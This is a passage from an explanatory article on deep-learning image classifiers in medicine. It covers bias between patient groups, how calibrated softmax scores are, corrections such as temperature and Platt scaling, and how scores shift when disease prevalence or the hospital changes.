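When prevalence differs between groups, a network can also look fair on one measure and unfair on another. Suppose it wrongly clears 20 per cent of ill people and correctly clears 80 per cent of healthy people in two groups of 1,000. If 600 people in the first group are ill, it clears 440 people, of whom 120 (27 per cent) are ill. If 300 in the second group are ill, it clears 620, of whom 60 (10 per cent) are ill. The error rates are the same, but a "no finding" result is much less trustworthy in the first group. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found in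 their own data that ill women were wrongly cleared more often than ill men, yet a woman with a "no finding" result was less likely to be ill than a man with the same result. Only a perfect network can equalise all these measures when prevalence differs.

Biased labels are harder to detect, because doctors underdiagnose some groups. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues cite chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lung disease that doctors miss more often in Black patients than in white ones. If a radiologist overlooks a disease, the image is labeled "healthy", and a network that repeats the mistake is scored as correct. In 2021, nobody had tested whether the software that extracts labels from reports was equally accurate for every group. Matching patients by age cannot correct biased labels, so someone would have to label the images again. The remaining gap for pleural effusion could therefore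 reflect worse detection, worse labels or both.

For skin images, researchers also disagree about how to define the groups. *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models* (2026) notes that the usual scale, Fitzpatrick skin type, was not designed as a general measure of skin tone, and that the dataset created to cover a wider range of tones is still small.

### Networks that can recognise race

*AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) showed that networks can be trained to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images. The AUC was 0.91 to 0.99 for X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT and 0.81 for mammograms. Radiologists had generally assumed that race does not show in an X-ray. The finding matters because a network could treat groups differently only if it could tell them apart.

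The researchers could not find the cue that lets networks recognise a patient's race from an image. Predicting race from body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and predicting it from the patients' diagnoses gave at most 0.61. In most cases, networks did nearly as well with one-ninth of a chest X-ray as with the whole image. They also recognised race in images filtered so heavily that a person could no longer make out any anatomy. Developers therefore cannot cover up the cue as they might cover a printed label.

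The result may not hold for every kind of scan. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that networks predicted age and sex well from heart ultrasound but race much less accurately. The researchers concluded that the networks' limited success with race came from other characteristics that differ between racial groups.

A network may also be able to recognise race without using it in a diagnosis. One common test takes a network trained to detect disease, keeps its filters fixed and trains a new last layer to predict race. If this works, the filters must carry information about race. Glocker and colleagues ran the test on a network trained only on everyday photographs, with no X-rays. It predicted race about as well as the disease network did, with AUCs of 0.77 to 0.79. The test therefore cannot show that a disease network relies on race. Their other checks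 found no strong evidence that the disease network did so, but could have missed a weak link.

*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared many networks. Those whose filters carried more information about age, race or sex tended to have larger differences between groups in how often they missed disease. For age and "no finding", the correlation was 0.82. This makes a shortcut more plausible, but a correlation across networks does not show how any one of them reached its scores.

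### Why corrections fail at the next hospital

The simplest correction is to set a separate threshold for each group. This can equalise the rate of missed disease, but the hospital must know each patient's group, and small groups provide too few cases to set a threshold reliably. Separate thresholds can also create a new difference between groups in the rate of false alarms.

Developers can also change the training, either by showing the network more images from under-represented groups or by penalising it when a second network can guess the patient's group from its features. Yang and colleagues tried several such methods on the Boston X-rays, training 3,456 networks. Without correction, the rate of missed disease differed between age groups by as much as 30 percentage points for some diagnoses. The gap for an enlarged heart was 20 points, and the better methods closed it with little loss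 of AUC.

The improvement often disappeared on X-rays from other hospitals. The researchers looked at 16 combinations of a diagnosis and a patient characteristic. In five of them, the networks with the smallest gaps in Boston tended to have the largest gaps elsewhere, and in three more the link was weak. The gap at a new hospital can be split into two parts:

new gap = old gap + (change in group A's error rate − change in group B's error rate)

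Correcting a network during training reduces only the gap between patient groups at the original hospital. The gap at a new hospital also depends on that hospital's scanners and patients. One network had almost no gap between men and women at Stanford, but on the Boston images its rate of wrongly cleared patients rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, widening the gap to 3.2 points. Networks whose filters carried the least information about patients' characteristics had smaller gaps at new hospitals on average, so Yang and colleagues recommend choosing networks on that basis. They also recommend that hospitals keep monitoring results for each group after they start using the system.

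Larger pre-trained models still have this problem. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) tested one built for chest X-rays in *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models*. *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography* (2026) summarises the results: the model performed 7 to 8 per cent below average for women on "no finding" and 11 to 12 per cent below average for Black patients on pleural effusion. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) examines a model that is not a plain CNN, because it was trained on both images and text. The rate at which it wrongly cleared patients differed by about 20 percentage points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40.

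### Which breast cancers are missed

The appearance of a cancer affects whether a network finds it. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* (2025) tested CNNs on small regions cut from mammograms. The networks were more likely to miss architectural distortion, a puckering of the breast tissue that often has no visible lump. This held after the researchers accounted for age, race and breast density. Neither race nor density was significantly linked to missed abnormalities, although density did affect false alarms.

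Scars and biopsy clips, the small markers doctors leave in the breast after taking a sample, also cause false alarms. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* (Ambinder, Paulbeck and colleagues, 2026) followed 24,427 screening mammograms at a US academic centre. Radiologists there read each image with the help of Transpara, a commercial product that rates the risk as low, intermediate or elevated and marks suspicious spots. The paper does not say what kind of network Transpara uses.

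| | No surgery or clip | Prior surgery | Clip only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | 19,287 | 2,647 | 2,493 |
| Cancers | 164 | 21 | 20 |
| Cancers rated intermediate or elevated | 151 (92%) | 19 (90%) | 18 (90%) |
| Women without cancer rated elevated | 2.7% | 5.9% | 6.2% |

False alarms roughly doubled, while sensitivity looked much the same. But the sensitivity estimate for women with clips comes from only 20 cancers, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 70 to 97 per cent, so the study could easily have missed a substantial drop.

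The usual method counts a cancer as found if the software gives a high rating, even if the software reacted to a scar and overlooked the cancer elsewhere in the breast. Ambinder and colleagues therefore also checked whether the software had marked the actual cancer, which it had in 175 of 205 cases (85 per cent). The software marks at most two spots per view, and the researchers suggest that scars and clips may sometimes use up both.

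Eighteen of the 205 were interval cancers, found within a year of a negative screen. Ten of these were in women with no surgery or clip, three in women with prior surgery and five in women with a clip. The tool rated eight of the 18 mammograms as low risk, marked the wrong place in seven and marked the cancer in three.

Three out of 18 is not a fair estimate of the tool's sensitivity. The radiologists could see its marks, so a cancer that it marked convincingly was likely to lead to a recall and never become an interval cancer. Nine of the 18 were found on MRI scans of women at high risk, and MRI can show cancers that a mammogram does not.

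Moshina, Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, examined how many interval cancers were visible at screening. Tomosynthesis takes X-rays from several angles and combines them into thin slices. The researchers studied 46 interval cancers diagnosed within two years of a negative screen in Bergen, Norway, and ran a newer version of Transpara on the screening images. Three radiologists, who knew where each cancer had later appeared, judged what had been visible.

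| What the radiologists saw at the cancer site | Cancers | Correctly marked by the software |
|---|---|---|
| An obvious finding | 8 | 5 |
| A subtle finding that might not justify recall | 10 | 5 |
| A non-specific finding | 9 | 5 |
| Nothing that would justify recall | 19 | 1 |
| Total | 46 | 16 (35%) |

The software marked the wrong place in 11 of the other 30 cases and gave the remaining 19 a low score and no mark. Probably no reader could have detected most of the 19 cancers in the "nothing" row. Seventeen of them were diagnosed in the second year after screening, so some may have grown after the screening. They were still not harmless, because all the invasive cancers among them were of intermediate or high grade.

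Both samples are small. The 95 per cent confidence interval is about 6 to 39 per cent for three out of 18, and about 23 to 49 per cent for 16 out of 46. Moshina and colleagues conclude that the software might have led to earlier diagnosis in about 20 per cent of cases, counting only the ten correctly marked cancers that showed an obvious or subtle finding. Earlier diagnosis would also have required a radiologist to act on the mark. In the US study, radiologists were shown correct marks for three interval cancers but did not recall the women. The tool had rated all three as intermediate risk, as it did about a third of the women without cancer.

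## Does a softmax score of 0.9 mean a 90 per cent chance of disease?

A score of 0.9 means a 90 per cent chance of disease only if the network is calibrated, and ordinary training does not guarantee calibration. The scores look like probabilities because they lie between 0 and 1. *Multiclass Calibration Assessment and Recalibration of Probability Predictions* (Vennos, Xing and Franck, 2026) describes a network that scored an unclear photograph 0.94 for "plane", although only 80 per cent of images with similar scores were planes.

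### What calibration means

For a yes-or-no finding, a network is calibrated if

P(disease | score = s) = s, for every s between 0 and 1

A network is calibrated if, among all the patients who receive the score s, the share with the disease is s. The Stanford patient in the first section scored 0.936 for pleural effusion. If that network were calibrated, about 94 of every 100 X-rays with the same score would show an effusion.

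When there are several classes, researchers usually check only the class with the highest score. They call that score the confidence, and the condition becomes

P(chosen class is correct | confidence = p) = p

The two definitions can give different answers for the same network. A disease score of 0.1 is also a confidence of 0.9 that the patient is healthy, so the cases with a confidence of 0.9 include both patients the network labels ill and patients it labels healthy. A doctor who wants to know what a disease score of 0.9 means needs the first definition.

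Calibration applies to groups of patients, so among those who score 0.9, some may have a 99 per cent chance of disease and others 80 per cent, as long as the average is 90 per cent. Later processing of the scores can undo calibration. The Stanford system, for example, reports the higher of the scores from two views, which would be too high on average even if each view's scores were calibrated.

### Why training makes scores too extreme

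With unlimited data, the network with the lowest possible cross-entropy loss would be perfectly calibrated, as Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, point out. Real training sets are finite, and a large network can classify nearly every image in them correctly. The loss does not stop falling at that point. For a diseased training image, it depends on the gap between the "present" and "absent" logits:

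| Logit gap | Score for disease | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 |
| 8 | 0.9997 | 0.0003 |

The network already classifies the image correctly in the first row. Widening the gap between the logits adds no information about the patient, but it lowers the loss, so training keeps widening it. This does little harm on the training images, where the network is almost always right, but its scores are still close to 0 or 1 on new images, where it makes more mistakes.

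*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) showed that modern networks can be poorly calibrated, whereas a 2005 study had found that neural networks were typically well calibrated on two-class problems. The 2017 paper compared a five-layer CNN, a 1998 design, with a newer 110-layer one on everyday pictures in 100 classes. The older network's average confidence was close to its accuracy. The newer network was more accurate, but its average confidence was much higher than its accuracy. During one training run, the error rate on new images fell from 29 to 27 per cent while the cross-entropy loss on those images rose, so the network was getting better at choosing the class but worse at estimating its chance of being right.

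Deeper and wider networks had larger calibration errors, as did networks trained with less weight decay, a penalty that keeps the weights small. Guo and colleagues did not claim that these features caused the errors.

Later work suggests that more accurate networks are not always worse calibrated. Minderer and colleagues compared 180 models on everyday photographs and found that several recent families were both accurate and well calibrated. These included vision transformers, which were among the best, and BiT, a family of CNNs. Within most families, larger models still had slightly higher calibration error. Increasing the number of pre-training images from 1.3 million to 300 million had no consistent effect on calibration. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) adds that overconfidence is not always the main fault. Some networks are underconfident,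 meaning that they are right more often than their scores suggest.

The gap between confidence and accuracy also varies in medical imaging. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (Penso, 2025) tested three CNN designs on each of three image collections. Before correction, the average gap ranged from 1.7 percentage points for one skin-lesion network to 13.1 for one colon-tissue network. Nobody can tell from the design alone whether a network's scores are trustworthy.

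### Extra weight for rare diseases

Medical image collections usually contain far more normal than abnormal images, which can bias a network's scores towards "normal" (Rajaraman, Ganesan and colleagues, 2022, *Deep learning model calibration for improving performance in class-imbalanced medical image classification*). To compensate, developers often give the scarce positive cases more weight in the loss, as Wang and colleagues did for pneumonia. This can help the network learn the disease, but it changes what the score means.

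Suppose the loss counts each positive case w times, and a patient's true chance of disease is q. The score that minimises the expected loss is no longer q but

score = wq / (wq + 1 − q)

If 1 per cent of patients have the disease, weighting positive images by 99 in the training loss gives the two classes equal influence. A patient with a 1 per cent chance of disease then scores 0.5, and a patient who scores 0.9 has only about an 8 per cent chance. Showing the network each positive image 99 times as often during training has the same effect.

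The distortion is easy to undo in principle, because the weight w adds the same amount, ln w, to every patient's logit. Here w is 99, so ln w is 4.6. A score of 0.9 has a logit of 2.2. Subtracting 4.6 gives −2.4, which the sigmoid converts to a corrected score of 0.08. The correction is exact only for an ideally trained network, so developers still need to compare the corrected scores with real outcomes.

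### Measuring the gap

The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the test cases into bins by confidence, often ten or 15 of equal width. For each bin they calculate the average confidence and the accuracy, which is the share of cases where the chosen class was correct. The ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of cases in each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_m / N) × |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

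Here n_m is the number of cases in bin m and N is the total. Take 1,000 cases in three bins:

| Cases | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| 300 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.030 |
| 200 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.000 |

The ECE is 0.025 + 0.030 + 0 = 0.055, or 5.5 percentage points.

A reliability diagram plots the same information, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical. The points for a perfectly calibrated network lie on the diagonal. In this example, the points at 0.95 and 0.80 fall below the diagonal, which shows overconfidence, and the point at 0.60 lies on it. The ECE cannot show whether a network is overconfident or underconfident, because it ignores the sign of each gap. Researchers often print a histogram alongside the diagram, because the diagram does not show how many cases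 each point represents.

### What a low ECE can hide

A network can have a very low ECE and still give misleading scores to the patients it rates most likely to be ill. Imagine 10,000 people, sorted this time by their score for disease. The network gives 9,900 of them a score of 0.01, and 1 per cent of those people are ill. It gives the other 100 a score of 0.9, but only half of them are ill. The gap for the second group is 0.4, but the group is so small that the ECE is just 0.004. *Average Calibration Losses for Reliable Uncertainty in Medical Image Segmentation* (Barfoot, Garcia-Peraza-Herrera and colleagues, 2025) describes an alternative that gives every bin equal weight, and another measure that reports only the largest gap, which here is 0.4.

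Sambyal, Niyaz and colleagues (2023) warn in *Understanding Calibration of Deep Neural Networks for Medical Image Classification* that errors can also cancel within a bin. If a network assigns a confidence of 0.8 to equal numbers of men and women, and is right for 95 per cent of the men and 65 per cent of the women, the gap between confidence and accuracy in that bin is zero. Researchers can find such differences only by measuring calibration separately for each group.

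The ECE also depends on the number of bins. Wide bins can hide differences between score and accuracy, while narrow bins contain few cases, so their measured accuracy varies by chance. With 20 cases in a bin and a true accuracy of 90 per cent, even a perfectly calibrated network would show a gap of about five percentage points on average. This chance variation may partly explain why, in *Independent evaluation of machine learning and deep learning models*, all five CNNs had a higher ECE on a small set of breast ultrasound images than on two sets of breast tissue images.

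Even perfect calibration does not make a network useful. If 1 per cent of a population has a disease, a program that gives everyone a score of 0.01 has an ECE of zero, but it cannot distinguish sick patients from healthy ones and its AUC is 0.5. For this reason, Horowitz and Gal (2026), in *Neighborhood Smoothing for Calibration*, choose between versions of a network by cross-entropy loss, which rises both when the scores are poorly calibrated and when they carry little information.

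The Brier score has the same advantage. It is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for disease and 0 for no disease:

Brier score = average of (score − outcome)²

The program that always gives 0.01 has a Brier score of 0.01 × 0.99² + 0.99 × 0.01² = 0.0099. The system from the first section flagged 585 of 10,000 people and found 90 of the 100 with the disease. If it gives each flagged person a score of 0.154 (90 out of 585) and everyone else 0.001 (10 out of 9,415), its Brier score is 0.0086, about 13 per cent lower, although both programs are calibrated, apart from rounding.

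When 1 per cent of patients have a disease, a program that gives everyone a 1 per cent chance of having it gets a Brier score of 0.0099. The score looks excellent, but the program is useless because it cannot distinguish sick patients from healthy ones. For a rare disease, a Brier score therefore means little until it is compared with the score of such a program. Some researchers, including Sambyal and colleagues, add up the squared differences for every class, which doubles the score when there are two classes.

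### Temperature scaling and Platt scaling

Developers can correct many overconfident networks without retraining them by using temperature scaling, which divides every logit by the same number, T, before the softmax. A T above 1 makes scores less extreme, and a T below 1 has the opposite effect. For example, logits of 2.2 for "present" and 0 for "absent" give a score of 0.90 for "present". With T = 2, the logits become 1.1 and 0, and the score falls to 0.75.

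A program finds T by trying values on a validation set and keeping the one with the lowest cross-entropy loss. Because the network did not train on these images, it makes some confident mistakes on them, and these add enough to the loss that a higher T reduces it. The filters, the weights and the class with the highest score stay the same. For a yes-or-no finding, the ranking of patients by score also stays the same, so the AUC does not change.

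Guo and colleagues used temperature scaling to reduce the ECE of their 110-layer network from 16.5 to 1.3 per cent. A more flexible method, which fits a matrix of numbers to the logits, raised the ECE to 25.5 per cent because it overfitted the small validation set. Temperature scaling has also worked well on medical images. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) cites an earlier study by the same researchers in which it cut the ECE by 85 to 95 per cent for every network they tested on cervical cell samples.

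The validation images must be new to the network. In *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models*, Asare (2026) found that 36 per cent of the test images in a public collection of brain MRI scans had a near-duplicate in the training data. Six networks reached 94.5 to 95.6 per cent accuracy on the full test set, but 90.3 to 91.7 per cent on images without duplicates or shared patients. If a validation set contained similar duplicates, the network would look more accurate than it is, and the fitted temperature T would be too low. The validation patients must also resemble the patients the hospital will use the network on, since calibration can fail after a dataset shift.

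Temperature scaling cannot correct every kind of error. A score of 0.5 corresponds to a logit gap of zero, and zero divided by any T is still zero. If extra weight for positive cases has given a score of 0.5 to patients with a 1 per cent chance of disease, no temperature will fix it. Platt scaling, an older method for yes-or-no findings, can, because it fits two numbers:

corrected score = sigmoid(a × logit + b)

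Temperature scaling is Platt scaling with b set to zero and a equal to 1/T, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes. Setting a to 1 and b to −4.6 undoes the weight of 99 in the earlier example, which temperature scaling cannot do. Platt scaling is therefore safer for a network trained with reweighted or resampled cases, if the validation set has the normal prevalence.

Both methods apply the same correction to every patient, so if two groups have the same logits, neither method can fix scores that are too high for one group and too low for the other. Both methods also need the logits, which a hospital can calculate for a yes-or-no finding as ln(score / (1 − score)), unless the product has rounded the score to 1.00.

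Scores need to be most accurate where an error could change a doctor's decision. If a clinic sends every patient with at least a 10 per cent chance of melanoma for a biopsy, an error near 0.1 can change who is sent, but a patient whose score is 0.95 when it should be 0.99 is sent either way. *Calibrating Where It Matters* (McKenna and Carse, 2024) modified temperature scaling to focus on scores likely to affect decisions, and improved calibration in that range for CNNs that classify skin images.

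### Changing the training instead

Other methods are meant to prevent extreme scores during training. Label smoothing replaces the labels 1 and 0 with less extreme values, such as 0.95 and 0.05. The loss is then lowest at a score of 0.95, so widening the logit gap beyond about 2.9 increases the loss. Focal loss reduces the influence of cases the network already classifies correctly with high confidence. In a common version, it multiplies each case's loss by (1 − p)², where p is the score for the correct class. This factor is 0.25 when p = 0.5 and 0.01 when p = 0.9.

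Horowitz and Gal point out that neither method leads to the true probabilities, even with unlimited data. The error can be large for rare diseases. With smoothed labels of 0.95 and 0.05, the ideal score for a patient whose chance of disease is 1 per cent is 0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.05, or about 0.06, which is about six times the true chance. Mixup trains the network on blends of two images and their labels. It can make the network underconfident if the blending is too strong, according to *Deep Neural Network Calibration by Reducing Classifier Shift with Stochastic Masking* (Ni, Zhao and colleagues, 2025).

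An ensemble averages the scores of several separately trained networks. If three networks give a patient scores of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.60, the average is 0.85, so disagreement makes the result less extreme. Ensembles need more computing and do not always help. In Asare's brain MRI study, they did not outperform the best single model. Averaging changes the calibration of the scores, so developers need to check the calibration of the combined score even if they have already corrected each network.

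Few medical studies allow a clean comparison of these methods. *Reliability-Aware Ensemble Classification Under Class Imbalance* (2026) cites a comparison on skin and tissue images as direct support for temperature scaling. *A Calibrated Multiexit Neural Network for Detecting Urothelial Cancer Cells* combined focal loss with temperature scaling and a new network design. The resulting network was more accurate and better calibrated than an ordinary CNN, but it is hard to tell how much each change contributed. Barfoot and colleagues cite a study of heart MRI in which a training penalty for confident mistakes lowered the ECE by 17 to 22 per cent. The reduction was much larger in the cervical study, but the images and networks were different.

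Sambyal and colleagues trained networks both to diagnose an image and to recognise how far it had been rotated. On retinal photographs, tissue slides and chest X-rays, networks that started from pre-trained weights and learned both tasks were significantly better calibrated than those trained only to diagnose, with similar or better accuracy.

Temperature scaling or Platt scaling is a sensible default, because both require little computation and developers can add them to a network trained by any of these methods.

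### Calibrating with wrong labels

All these corrections compare scores with labels, and medical labels are often wrong. Suppose a two-class network makes a group of predictions with a confidence of 0.9, and 90 per cent of them are right. If 20 per cent of the validation labels are wrong at random, only 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74 per cent of the predictions will appear to be right. Temperature scaling would then lower the scores, although they were correct.

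Penso tested this by training networks on the original labels and then changing 20 per cent of the labels in the validation set. The table shows the ECE, in per cent, for one CNN design, measured against the original test labels.

| Images | No correction | Temperature scaling, original labels | Temperature scaling, 20% wrong labels | Noise-aware version, 20% wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 4.5 | 1.4 | 11.8 | 1.3 |
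| Skin lesions | 1.7 | 0.6 | 16.5 | 1.4 |
| Colon tissue | 11.5 | 2.3 | 12.9 | 2.5 |

With wrong labels, ordinary temperature scaling made all three networks worse than if Penso had left them alone. The noise-aware version reverses the calculation above. If the share of wrong labels is e and there are two classes,

true accuracy = (apparent accuracy − e) / (1 − 2e)

which gives (0.74 − 0.2) / 0.6 = 0.9. The method does not need to identify which labels are wrong, only how common the errors are in each bin.

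Calibration was more sensitive to wrong labels than training was. In another experiment on skin lesions, Penso corrupted 20 per cent of both the training and the validation labels, and used a training method designed to cope with such errors. Accuracy fell only from 90.9 to 89.8 per cent, but ordinary temperature scaling raised the ECE from 3.5 to 12.3 per cent.

The noise-aware method is less reliable when nobody knows the rate of labelling errors. Penso estimated it from the training data, which worked fairly well when the classes were balanced. The estimate was poor on the full NIH chest X-ray collection, where more than 60 per cent of the images used were labelled "no finding". With 5 per cent of labels wrong, the noise-aware version had an ECE of 12.9 per cent, compared with 5.7 per cent for ordinary temperature scaling. The method also assumes that, for a given true diagnosis, labelling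 errors don't depend on the image. Real labelling errors probably cluster in ambiguous images, where the network is also more likely to be wrong.

Even a small error rate in the labels matters when a disease is rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 patients have a disease, and the labelling software finds them all but wrongly labels 2 per cent of the healthy patients as positive. About two-thirds of the 298 positive labels are then wrong. A network calibrated to these labels would give an average score of about 0.03, three times the true prevalence.

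A developer who tests the network on labels from the same software will not notice the labelling errors, because the scores agree with the labels. Only about half of the enlarged-heart labels that Oakden-Rayner checked were correct by ordinary clinical standards. A score of 0.9 for that label could therefore be an accurate estimate of the chance that the software would extract it from the report, but far too high for the chance that the patient has an enlarged heart.

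### Risk scores from 1 to 10

Some commercial products show a grade from 1 to 10 instead of a score between 0 and 1. Such a grade is usually a rank, in which case a 9 does not mean a 90 per cent chance of cancer. For example, if the maker sets the boundaries so that each grade covers a tenth of the mammograms in a reference set, a 10 means that the mammogram scored higher than about 90 per cent of that set.

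In a group of 10,000 screened women, 1,000 receive a score of 10. If 8 in 1,000 screened women have cancer, 80 of the group do. Even if all 80 received a 10, a woman with that score would have only an 8 per cent chance of cancer.

The steps between grades are also unequal. If 64 of the 80 cancers were graded 10, six were graded 9 and one was graded 5, the chance of cancer would be 6.4 per cent at grade 10, 0.6 per cent at grade 9 and 0.1 per cent at grade 5. Moving from 9 to 10 would multiply the risk by more than ten, while moving between two low grades might hardly change it.

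Verbal ratings also need careful interpretation. In the US study by Ambinder and colleagues, roughly 1 in 50 of the women whom Transpara rated as intermediate or elevated risk had cancer. Cancer was much less common among women rated low risk, but about 1 in 900 of them still had it.

A clinician can use a grade to decide which images deserve a closer look, but needs more information to tell a patient her risk. The maker or the hospital would have to follow women with each grade long enough to include interval cancers, then count how many had cancer. The resulting percentages would apply to similar women and the same version of the software. A grade of 7 from another product, or from the next version, may correspond to a different risk.

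## Does calibration survive a new hospital or a rarer disease?

Calibration usually does not survive either change without adjustment. It compares a network's scores with the outcomes of a particular group of patients. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2020) point out in *Privacy Preserving Recalibration under Domain Shift* that a network can be calibrated for one population and not for another. If the new hospital differs only in how common the disease is, a short calculation corrects the scores. If the images also look different, the hospital generally needs its own labelled cases.

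### The arithmetic of a rarer disease

Bayes' rule is easiest to apply with odds, the chance of having the disease divided by the chance of not having it. A chance of 0.9 is odds of 9, and a prevalence of 1 per cent is odds of 1/99. The rule is

odds after seeing the image = odds before seeing it × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more common such an image is among people with the disease than among people without it.

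Suppose a developer calibrated a network on a collection in which half the patients had the disease. The odds of disease before seeing the image were 1, so a score of 0.9 (odds of 9) implies a likelihood ratio of 9. In a screening programme where 1 per cent of people have the disease, the same image gives odds of 9 × 1/99 = 0.091, or a chance of about 8 per cent.

| Score, calibrated at 50% prevalence | True chance at 10% prevalence | True chance at 1% prevalence |
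|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 10% | 1% |
| 0.90 | 50% | 8% |
| 0.99 | 92% | 50% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 91% |

A network underestimates risk when the disease is more common at the new site than in the population it was calibrated for. If a network calibrated for screening at 1 per cent prevalence is used in a clinic with 10 per cent prevalence, a patient who scores 0.08 has about a 50 per cent chance of disease. A doctor who read that score as an 8 per cent risk might send the patient home.

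*Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026) lists patient selection and season among the common causes of changes in disease prevalence. Developers also create such changes when they collect similar numbers of images with and without a disease that is rare in practice.

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into an addition:

new logit = old logit + ln(new prevalence odds / old prevalence odds)

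In the example, the correction adds ln(1/99), or about −4.6, to every patient's logit, the same shift that undoes a training weight of 99. Platt scaling can make this shift because it adds a constant to the logit, but temperature scaling cannot because it only divides the logit. Turning a logit of 2.2 into −2.4 would take a temperature of about −0.9, and a negative temperature would reverse the patients' ranking.

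The correction leaves the AUC unchanged. A threshold set on the old scores also keeps its sensitivity and specificity, as long as the disease looks the same in both places. But a rule such as "biopsy anyone with at least a 10 per cent chance of cancer" works only with the corrected scores.

### Thirty tasks with a simulated change in prevalence

Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023) measured the effect in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*. They trained networks on 30 public medical tasks, including X-rays, retinal photographs, MRI scans and endoscopy. They set aside 30 per cent of each dataset and drew test sets from it in which the most common class was up to ten times as frequent as the rarest.

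Their correction, affine scaling, divides the logits by a temperature and adds a separate number for each class. A program fits these numbers on the developer's validation images by minimising cross-entropy loss, after weighting each class by

weight = expected prevalence at the new site / prevalence in the validation set

If prevalence falls from 50 to 1 per cent, each diseased case gets a weight of 0.02 and each healthy case a weight of 1.98. The new hospital only has to supply an estimate of its prevalence and does not have to label any images.

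Calibration error grew as the prevalence moved away from that of the development data, even with temperature scaling. Weighted affine scaling kept the error close to zero throughout. It also reduced the networks' mistakes, all counted as equally serious, by an average of 25 per cent compared with no recalibration.

When a disease becomes rarer, correcting for its new prevalence lowers every score, and a patient who scored 0.9 may fall below a threshold of 0.5. This removes many false alarms but adds some false negatives, so the model can make fewer mistakes overall and still miss more disease. A hospital that considers a miss worse than a false alarm would need a lower threshold for the corrected scores.

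The experiment shows that the calculation works when its assumption holds. The new test sets came from the same collections as the training images, so the disease was bound to look the same. The lowest prevalence in a two-class task was about 9 per cent, far above that of most cancers in screening. Small errors in the estimated prevalence did little harm here, but they matter more when the disease is rare. If a hospital enters 2 per cent when the true prevalence is 1 per cent, the odds double and the 8 per cent in the example becomes nearly 16.

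Researchers seldom report making any such correction. Godau and colleagues found 53 papers from January 2020 to early March 2023 that used the same data, and only one explicitly mentioned recalibration.

### When the disease looks different

*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) states the assumption behind the formula as

p_new(image | diagnosis) = p_old(image | diagnosis)

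The assumption is that people with the disease produce the same range of images in both places, and that people without it do too. A new scanner or a change in the stage of disease can break this assumption. Breast cancers found at screening, for example, tend to be smaller than those in women who come to a clinic with a lump. If a network is moved from the clinic to screening, the cancers it has to detect are both rarer and harder to see. The likelihood ratio of 9 is then wrong, and knowing the exact prevalence will not correct it.

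The assumption also matters when a hospital does not know its prevalence and asks software to estimate it. *Navigating prevalence shifts in image analysis algorithm deployment* (2025) reports that such estimates can be accurate and reliable. One simple method starts from the share of images the network flags:

prevalence = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

If a network with a sensitivity of 90 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent flags 5.85 per cent of images, the estimated prevalence is 1 per cent. If a new scanner raises the false-alarm rate to 10 per cent while the prevalence stays the same, the network flags 10.8 per cent of images. The formula still uses the old false-alarm rate, so it gives a prevalence of 6.8 per cent. A correction based on that figure would multiply every patient's predicted odds of disease by about seven, even though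 the scores were already too high.

Gao, Kwon and Ramirez (2026) observed this kind of failure in the opposite direction in *Distilling Pathology Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification*. They trained small CNNs to tell dividing cells from look-alikes in breast cancer slides from two scanners, then tested them on a third. On one scanner, 35 per cent of the cells were dividing, but the network classified only 21 per cent as positive. Three methods estimated the prevalence of dividing cells at 4 to 9 per cent, so using those estimates to correct the scores would have lowered scores that were already too low.

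A different repair worked much better. The small network had learned from a larger one that performed well on new scanners. Gao and colleagues added one number to all the small network's logits, chosen so that its scores agreed with the larger network's on unlabelled images from the new scanner. With five images, containing about 150 cells, this did almost as well as a threshold chosen with the new scanner's labels. The method depends on the larger network being reliable on the new scanner, and a hospital needs labels to check that.

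### From Stanford to Boston

In practice, moving a model to another hospital changes several things at once. In *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026) trained two CNNs, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, on 191,027 frontal chest X-rays from Stanford's CheXpert collection. They tested them on the MIMIC-CXR collection from Boston, using 1,816 images for pneumothorax and 1,702 for pleural effusion. The table gives the AUC with its 95 per cent confidence interval.

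| | Stanford | Boston | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, ResNet | 0.914 (0.809–0.989) | 0.836 (0.795–0.875) | 7.8 |
| Pneumothorax, DenseNet | 0.935 (0.872–0.989) | 0.810 (0.763–0.852) | 12.5 |
| Effusion, ResNet | 0.932 (0.897–0.963) | 0.855 (0.837–0.873) | 7.7 |
| Effusion, DenseNet | 0.926 (0.889–0.959) | 0.853 (0.835–0.871) | 7.3 |

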